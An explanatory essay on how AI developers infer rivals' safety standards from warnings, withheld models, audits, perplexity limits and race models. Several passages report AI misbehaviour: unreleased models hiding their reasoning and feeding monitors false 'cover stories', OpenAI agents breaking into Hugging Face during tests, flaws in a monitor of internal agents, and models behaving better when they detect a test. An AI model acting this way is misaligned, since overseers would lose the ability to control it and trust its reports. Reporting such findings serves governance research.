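At *b* = 1, the model also has an outcome in which no laboratory warns. Each laboratory expects that if it warned, the rival would assume it was advanced and would certainly accelerate, so it would lose at least as much as the 1 it could gain. This outcome is possible whenever *b* is no greater than K_L. It fails the D1 test described earlier because a laboratory that is not advanced would gain from warning under a wider range of rival responses than an advanced one would. The rival should therefore infer that a surprise warning came from a less advanced laboratory, which would not be worth chasing. Real companies might not reason that far, and an industry could stay silent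 because every company fears being chased.

Vague news of others' progress can help prompt a laboratory to pursue similar results, as happened in mathematics in 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) recounts that it set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. Within days, a group of about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI later realised that the rumour concerned an Anthropic employee and a New York University mathematician, who had solved a related but different problem, so it had responded to more progress than they had made. OpenAI also cited its model's own sudden improvement as a motive. No safety hazard was involved, so the episode does not show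 whether a confirmed danger would have discouraged the effort.

### Accident risk and rewards for warning

A warning prompts defenders to repair the flaw, but it may also lead the rival to take more risks to catch up. Ding proves that voluntary warnings still reduce the overall chance of an accident if the sender's only reward is lower accident risk. Such a laboratory spends resources preparing the warning and may lose part of its lead, so it would send one only if it expected the defenders' repairs to reduce risk by more than the faster rival increased it.

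Suppose defenders reduce the chance of an industry-wide accident by 3 percentage points after a warning, and an accelerating rival raises it by 4. An accident would lower the laboratory's payoff by 25, so the defenders' work adds 0.75 to that payoff. The rival's acceleration lowers it by 1, and an advanced laboratory loses another 1 in competition, which gives the earlier K_L and K_H. Any part of *b* above 0.75 must come from an external reward. The table shows the average effect across all laboratories with hazard evidence, including those that stay silent.

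| External reward | *b* | Warnings followed by acceleration | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 19% | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 37.5% | −0.14 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 50% | −0.12 |
| 2.25 | 3 | 75% | 0 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 100% | +0.24 |

A small reward helps because a laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others, so it warns too rarely. When the reward exceeds 0.75, the added racing outweighs the benefit of further warnings, and when it exceeds 2.25, the public would be safer if nobody could warn. If a laboratory's own loss from an accident were large enough, the best reward would be zero.

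Ding counts cash, publicity and legal protection as external rewards. Altman's complaint therefore matters to the theory even if every claim about Mythos Preview was true. If Anthropic expected its announcement to attract customers, it might have made the announcement without expecting the risk of an accident to fall. The guarantee also fails if a warning protects the sender's own users while the resulting race endangers other people.

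Private warnings to defenders can reduce racing. Suppose *b* is 2 and laboratories can also use a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders, reduces accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, and brings the same external reward. A public warning is then worth only 0.25 more to the laboratory than a private one. An advanced laboratory will warn publicly only if it expects to lose no more than 0.25 by doing so, so the rival can accelerate after at most one public warning in eight, down from one in two. The share of laboratories that report the hazard, publicly or privately, rises from 10 to 17.5 per cent among advanced ones and from 15 to 18.75 per cent among the rest. But this works only if the private reports stay hidden from rivals, and Anthropic could not have hidden a warning from Google by sending it to the Glasswing partners, because Google is one of them.

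### What a warning implies about a safety standard

The laboratories in Ding's model differ in their progress and in how much they lose by issuing a warning, but all accept the same amount of risk. They also choose whether to warn, not whether to deploy, whereas a real company could withhold an AI system and say nothing. Ding's model therefore has no direct result about safety standards, but a small change to it gives one.

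Suppose half the laboratories are strict and half are lax, with the same share of each being advanced. The strict ones weigh an accident twice as heavily, at 50 instead of 25, which would also make them stop deploying at a lower level of risk. There is no external reward. The rival again accelerates after a quarter of warnings, and laboratories with hazard evidence warn at these rates:

| | Advanced | Not advanced |
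|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7.5% | 10% |
| Lax | 2.5% | 5% |

Of 1,000 strict laboratories with such evidence, 85 warn, compared with 35 of 1,000 lax ones. A warning therefore raises the rival's belief that the sender is strict from 50 to about 71 per cent. The rival can reasonably become more confident that the sender is strict and still speed up, because what it gains by speeding up depends on the sender's progress.

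A rival learns very little from a laboratory's silence. In this example, more than 90 per cent of strict laboratories say nothing, and advanced strict laboratories warn less often than other strict ones. Even if a rival later learned that a laboratory had found a hazard and kept quiet, that alone would lower the rival's estimate of the chance that the laboratory is strict only from 50 to 49 per cent.

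A large external reward reverses the inference. If the reward is 4, the rival accelerates after every warning, and a warning now makes an accident more likely. Strict laboratories are more concerned about that risk, so they warn slightly less often than lax ones. Among advanced laboratories, strict ones warn 25 per cent of the time and lax ones 27.5 per cent. Among less advanced laboratories, the rates are 35 and 37.5 per cent. A warning therefore lowers the rival's estimate of the probability that the laboratory is strict to 48 per cent.

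A company's decision to withhold a model is evidence about its safety standard, separate from any evidence it publishes about what the model can do. But a lax developer would also withhold an extremely risky system, so the more alarming the published evidence, the less the decision to withhold reveals about the company's standard.

Rivals could learn more about Anthropic's standard from its decision if a company with a similar model had chosen differently. In further tests by the AI Security Institute, reported in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's result in April. OpenAI wrote in April that it expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its upcoming, more powerful models, while Anthropic was still developing the safeguards it wanted before a general release. If the two companies faced similar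 dangers, OpenAI either accepted more risk or had more confidence in its safeguards, but one simulated attack is too narrow a test to show that the dangers were similar.

### When a large lead discourages the rival

The rival in Ding's model accelerates because it can still catch up. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies a race in which catching up can be much harder. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and each chooses how hard to work. A firm with no breakthrough works less if it knows its rival has one, because it is less likely to win. A firm with one breakthrough works harder if it learns that its rival also has one, because the two are level.

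If firms do not discount future profits, Kocourek's equations imply that a firm with no breakthrough reduces its effort by about 30 per cent when its rival makes the first one, and that a firm with one breakthrough raises its effort by about 75 per cent when its rival catches up. The same announcement could therefore lead a close competitor to increase its effort and a distant one to reduce it.

Kocourek also asks when a firm would choose to reveal its first breakthrough, assuming the firm can prove it has one without giving away the technology. If research is difficult, the firm reveals the breakthrough at once, because its rival probably doesn't have one and will be discouraged. If research is easy, the firm keeps quiet, because the rival will soon catch up, and knowing about the firm's breakthrough would then make it work harder. At intermediate difficulty, each firm would rather let the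 other reveal first.

Ding notes that an insurmountable lead would reverse the warning model's results in the same way. An advanced laboratory would then want its rival to know about its progress, and warning of danger would be a convenient way to prove it. Advanced laboratories would therefore warn more often, but their warnings would be weaker evidence of caution, since a lax laboratory could issue one just to drive competitors away.

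GPT-5.5's result suggests that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in April was not the kind that would make a rival give up. Anthropic's announcement risked making OpenAI hurry instead. A smaller developer with no comparable model might have moved its researchers to a market where it had a better chance.

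## Internal use, secrecy and independent testing

A company that withholds a model from its customers can usually let its own staff keep using it. Rivals see no release, but the company has still deployed the system and may be taking serious risks with it. Public releases are therefore a poor guide to how much a developer deploys. A company that withholds a model also gives up less than it appears to, and its decision is weaker evidence of high safety standards than it seems.

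### A cheaper delay

In the earlier example, a delay had a net cost of 3 for the strict developer and 8 for the lax one, so only the strict one delayed when a reputation for strictness was worth 5. Now suppose each can recover 6 of the 10 units of lost profit by using the model in its own research, and that internal use causes half the harm of a release. Withholding the model from customers then loses each developer 4 units of profit. The harm avoided is worth 3.5 to the strict developer, down from 7, and 1 to the lax one, down from 2. The net costs drop to 0.5 and 3, both below 5, so the lax developer can gain by imitating the strict one. In equilibrium, the lax developer withholds the model two times in three, and a delay raises the rival's estimate of the probability that a developer is strict only from 0.5 to 0.6.

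A developer with lax safety standards might withhold a model even when nobody was watching, if chips were scarce and its own researchers could use them better than customers could.

Internal deployment has risks of its own, so a developer's safety standard applies to it too. A company can vet its staff more easily than the public, which makes deliberate misuse less likely. But a model that helps with research may have access to the company's code and computers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) mentions a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in which two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. If a company withholds a model from the public because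 criminals might misuse it, but lets the model write the company's own software, a rival learns something about how much misuse risk the company tolerates but very little about whether it would deploy a model that might misbehave by itself.

### Staff doubts in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released. In internal tests the models had become difficult or impossible to control, and some hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false "cover story" about it. Mills also attributes the Hugging Face break-in to unreleased models.

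Some of the employees and outside researchers thought the control problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option was to reserve the most advanced models for internal use. A rival could not easily distinguish this from a halt in training, because it would see no new products in either case. But a company that stopped training would give up the benefits of a stronger model, while one that kept its models to itself might gain a research advantage.

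OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed to the company's delay in training a recent model. That delay is better evidence of restraint than withholding a finished model would be, since a company cannot use a model it has not trained.

Several employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Their fears do not show that either company is strict, since even a lax developer would hesitate to sell a model it could not control.

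### Partial release

Many companies choose something between internal use and full release. Suppose a developer scores a model's risk at 2 if only its staff use it, 4 if vetted partners can use it too, and 7 if anybody can. If the developer opens the model to partners but not to the public, its standard is at least 4 and below 7. A rival can therefore infer both a lower and an upper limit from one model, when it would otherwise need to see one system released and another withheld. Rivals can learn this from Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to selected partners, provided they can estimate how much riskier a general release would have been.

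Partial release also loses the developer less revenue than withholding a model completely, because partners may pay for access. A company short of chips might start with a few large customers regardless of safety concerns. Some people told Axios that companies could keep their most advanced models internal and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Outsiders could judge those products but would find it harder to test the models.

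### Why silence is not always bad news

A rival could make a sounder inference if developers could prove their claims. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why even a seller with bad news might have to reveal it when claims can be proved. Suppose developers' safety standards are spread evenly from 0 to 10 on the risk scale, an auditor will certify any developer's standard for free, and every developer wants rivals to think its standard is low. If nobody got a certificate, the rival would assume the average, 5, so every developer with a standard below 5 would get one. The rival would then assume that the rest averaged 7.5, so those between 5 and 7.5 would get one too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only the most lax developers have no certificate, and the rival correctly assumes that their standards are near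 10.

Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive. Suppose a certificate costs as much as a developer would gain from lowering the rival's estimate of its standard by 2 points. Developers with standards above 6 then go without, and the rival assumes that they average 8. A developer at exactly 6 could use a certificate to lower that estimate by 2 points, but the gain would only cover the cost. If a certificate cost as much as a 5-point reduction is worth, nobody would get one. Real audits are also slow and laborious. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying one question.

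Proving that it meets a safety standard can also force a developer to reveal secrets, and a developer with a large lead has the most to lose. If a developer stays silent, a rival may be unable to tell whether its standards are lax or it is protecting a lead. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a company's claims without passing on the evidence, and notes that inspectors already check chemical factories for weapons production while protecting the owners' intellectual property.

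The rival may also not know whether a silent developer has any proof. Suppose half of all developers have no usable evidence of their standard, and proof is free for the rest. Developers with evidence and a standard above about 5.9 can now stay silent, because the rival can't distinguish them from those without evidence. The rival estimates a silent developer's standard at about 5.9, only slightly worse than the overall average of 5.

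This kind of ignorance is plausible in AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote in November that AI was speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

No auditor could issue the certificate in this example, because a safety standard concerns what a company would do with systems it may not have built yet. Auditors can check test results, computer logs and spending, but a rival still has to infer the standard from those.

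### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can learn a lot, though little of it may reach a rival. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of their training, data on computing power and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR staff also held about fifteen interviews, but they did not ask to use the unreleased models and did not get to use them.

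METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the evaluators. They thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

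Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, argues that the scores of internal models made a lasting acceleration in progress much harder to deny. He says someone who looked only at public models could believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

The finding also suggests how valuable a withheld model can be to its owner. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the doubling to estimate how much faster researchers' labour became. Progress depends on both computing power and algorithms, so if computing power grew no faster than before, algorithms had to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas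 get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Both figures are very rough, but a company that believed them might value internal use more than the sales it lost by withholding a model.

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore knew that the evidence existed, which removes one obstacle to unravelling. But they had no good reason to treat the gaps as bad news about safety, because Anthropic's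 explanation would apply equally to evidence that made the company look careful.

Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. A rival could have learned more about the company's priorities from that split than from the speed of its research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how it allocates computing power, but a rival has to take them largely on trust until outsiders verify them.

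METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. This matters because Anthropic's policy sets a safety threshold at a doubling in the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

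Anthropic may have believed its public wording, since it thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. A rival that uses published estimates to bracket a company's standard can still misjudge it if internal estimates are higher. If a company releases a model whose risk it scores at 6 privately and 5 publicly, the rival concludes that the company's standard is at least 5 when it is at least 6, so the company looks stricter than it is.

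Outside review had also exposed weaknesses in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone.

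Evaluators depend on companies for access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. That gives METR a reason to soften its judgements, so its criticism deserves more weight than its praise.

### What tests of released models miss

Outside tests of a released model can supply the risk scores a rival lacks, and testers can measure different companies' models in the same way. But such tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but said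 a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. A rival using such results may therefore set the lower end of its bracket too low.

An outside assessment that relies on information from the developer gives rivals a less independent check on that developer. METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary (METR 2026).

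Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

Even a perfect test of a released product would not show a rival what the developer believed when it made its decision or what it was running internally. Brundage worries that a company might deceive auditors in choosing which model to show them, and proposes paying whistleblowers who expose false claims, as American regulators do for financial fraud. Employees are among the few people who could tell a rival or a regulator that the wrong model was tested.

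### A common yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that would apply before release. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its score, also called its loss, is

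log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

where *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea of common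 limits.

The data were informative even without an agreement. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's score had been falling by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

A limit of this kind has an advantage over watching releases because it would also restrain what companies can train for internal use. But if every developer stopped at the same score, a rival still wouldn't know which ones had strict safety standards, as with the penalties discussed earlier.

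Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores are not comparable. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If one model's errors on a passage add up to 90 over 100 tokens, it scores 0.90. A model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 130 tokens scores 0.69, so it would look much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, raised this problem because Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it would not be hard. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026),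 in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

Kaplan's objection about later training is harder to answer. Perplexity does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both score about 0.904, but Anthropic's capability index gives them 127 and 142.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, while its models improved greatly.

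Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved over time about 52 per cent as fast as the best models did. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. A developer could therefore visibly stop at the agreed score while continuing to make its internal models more capable.

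Developers could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, so it would appear far from the limit. Auditors would catch this crude trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data. Companies could also keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, then advance quickly once it was lifted or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

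Pachocki named no such party, and neither did Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in an essay of 30 November. Without one, a company's score is weak evidence, because a developer near the limit would have an incentive to report a worse score than it had. The exchange did lead both companies to publish data that such companies rarely share, although Pachocki acknowledged that this showed competitors where OpenAI stood. Brundage had recommended this kind of sharing, in which each side reveals a little more as the other reciprocates.

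Kaplan also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. They could check both which models the company had trained and how it was using them internally, which no perplexity score can show. How much a rival learned would depend on whether the evaluators could publish their findings, and METR's redacted report suggests that Anthropic would want to keep much of them private.

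## How beliefs about a rival change a developer's own caution

OpenAI and Anthropic both account for competitors in their safety policies, so each company's beliefs about its rivals can change what it releases. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to respond to a careless competitor. Since February 2026, Anthropic's promises to delay have depended on how close and how careful its competitors are.

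### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which safeguards a model needs once its abilities reach a dangerous level, either "High" or the more serious "Critical". Under the April 2025 version, if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area, such as biology or cybersecurity.

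To adjust its requirements in response to a competitor, OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's, and it must share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which OpenAI had summarised as "we may adjust our requirements".

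The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks because small increases from several developers can add up. Suppose a competitor's release has created a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI might reasonably call that increase small, but ten developers reasoning the same way would together add 3 points. The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor doesn't prevent this, because the minimum it sets depends on the safeguards of the least careful company.

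The requirement for confirmation should stop OpenAI from acting on a guess about a rival's safety standard. But in ordinary reviews, an internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions, including confirmation, to this step.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was about to change. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment, but it gave no new wording and did not mention the clause. OpenAI was still judging Astra under the existing framework on 1 September and does not appear to have published a replacement since. The clause probably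 still stands, but it is unknown whether the rewrite will keep it.

### Hidden capability and hidden standards

Competition can make a developer less careful even without such a clause. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams with different capabilities racing to build a transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will cause no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if another team wins safely. That in-between payoff is lower when the teams are more hostile to each other.

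Suppose two teams are so hostile that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. One has a capability of 0.7 and the other 0.4, and both know this. The leader sets its safety level at only 0.3, because the weaker team could win against a higher level by dropping nearly all its precautions. The chance of disaster is then 70 per cent. With a lead of only 0.1, it would be 90 per cent.

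Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's, and concluded that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two hostile teams each have a capability that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent when neither team knows either capability, and averages 67 per cent both when each knows only its own and when both capabilities are public. Learning the rival's capability in this example therefore doesn't change the average danger, but concentrates it in close races.

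Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also studied hidden capability in a 2024 paper on international technology races. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe it in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* as an analysis of how incomplete information about differing capabilities affects investment in safety. In both this paper and the previous one, competitors are uncertain about capability rather than about how much risk a rival will accept.

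Suppose the race is changed slightly, so that a developer faces an equally capable, hostile rival whose standard is fixed but unknown to the developer. A strict rival takes a 20 per cent risk of disaster and a lax one takes an 80 per cent risk. The developer wins if it takes at least as much risk as its rival. If it takes a 20 per cent risk, it beats only a strict rival, so its expected payoff is 0.8 times the probability that the rival is strict. If it takes an 80 per cent risk, it always wins, but its expected payoff is 0.2. It should therefore take the smaller risk if it believes there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival is strict. Evidence that raised this belief from 20 to 30 per cent would cut the risk it takes from 80 to 20 per cent.

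News about a rival's capability can have the opposite effect. If the developer learned that a strict rival was 0.3 ahead in capability, it would have to accept a 50 per cent risk to win. A company that withholds a powerful model may reveal both its strict safety standards and its capability.

### Racing, pacing and a shared disaster

The teams in these examples choose their precautions once, but companies can change pace repeatedly as they watch each other. The economists Fudenberg and Koh modelled this in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development so that safety work could catch up.

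Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. The *safety threshold*, the highest capability that carries no risk, rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions advance. It describes the world's readiness and is the same for both firms, unlike a developer's safety standard. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur, and the risk never falls as the firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

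A firm's rate of profit is

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is greater than β. *Pacing* at the threshold means advancing at speed *g*, which avoids all risk. If the rate of disasters above the threshold is a constant λ, the equilibria depend on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
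- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every opportunity is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get by racing together instead of pacing. The upper cutoff is the extra growth a single firm gets by racing when its rival will race anyway. The upper cutoff is higher because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether or not the firm slows down. If the risk grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable.

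For illustration, let α be 0.4, β 0.2, *g* 0.5 and the annual discount rate 0.3. The cutoffs are then 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives the value of each course of action, in years of profit at the initial rate, to one of two level firms that start at the threshold.

| Disaster rate per year (λ) | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | 4.0 | Either |
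| 0.25 | 5.0 | 2.9 | Pacing |

At a rate of 0.15, both firms would rather pace, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate if it slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, but 0.3448 if it races immediately. Firms can sustain pacing if each will pace for as long as the other does and race forever once the other stops.

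The two firms in the model have identical preferences, but they may race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. A developer that races may be as cautious as one that paces but trust its competitor less, so its speed doesn't prove that its safety standard is lax.

Faster safety progress, a higher risk of disaster and greater patience all favour pacing. Pacing would also be more attractive to firms that cared about the harm a disaster does to society as well as to their own profits. Caring about that wider harm is the closest thing in the model to a stricter safety standard.

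### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In a second version of the model, a new capability becomes visible only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. One firm can then race while its rival sees nothing unusual and continues to pace. If *g* is 0.5, a year of undetected racing gives the cheating firm a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it cannot close the gap while the cheating firm keeps racing.

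With the numbers above and a disaster rate of 0.15, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is no longer than about 3.1 years. At a rate of 0.12 the limit drops to about 13 months, and at 0.11 to about six months. At rates of 0.2 and above, the firms can sustain pacing however long the lag is, because the risk alone is enough to discourage racing.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms know each other's preferences, but a similar calculation gives the confidence a developer would need if it did not know its rival's. Suppose the rival is either a conditional pacer, which slows down until it sees the developer race, or a firm that races regardless. The developer can race from the start or pace until it sees the rival racing. At a disaster rate of 0.15, pacing is worthwhile if the developer thinks the chance of a conditional pacer is above 31 per cent with a six-month observation lag, 51 per cent with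 a one-year lag and 77 per cent with a two-year lag. A developer that learns about its rival's capability sooner can therefore justify pacing with less confidence in the rival's intentions.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, by contrast, knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. Their teams use it to decide how far to cut a single set of precautions, while the firms here also use it to detect when a rival has broken an understanding and to respond. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help when companies are already trying to slow down together than when each is only trying to win.

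Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting outside evaluators such as METR. This would work only if the findings reached rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to make monitoring and coordination easier.

The model also assumes that a new capability creates no risk until its owner deploys it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests, so a company that races in secret may cause a disaster before its rivals know there is a race.

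### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a competitor's choices in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs as companies and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 unit of experimental money if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6.

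The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a 60 per cent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

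The table shows expected earnings for players who make the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round onward.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

When the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would do much better than two who always chose Unsafe. Yet participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time, possibly because one unsafe choice can be enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who never did would take the whole prize with a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for a tie.

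Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting the data that people would make safer choices at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that their general appetite for risk would affect what they chose. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent condition later. Unsafe choices were more common in that condition, but the difference was not significant after controlling for participants' characteristics.

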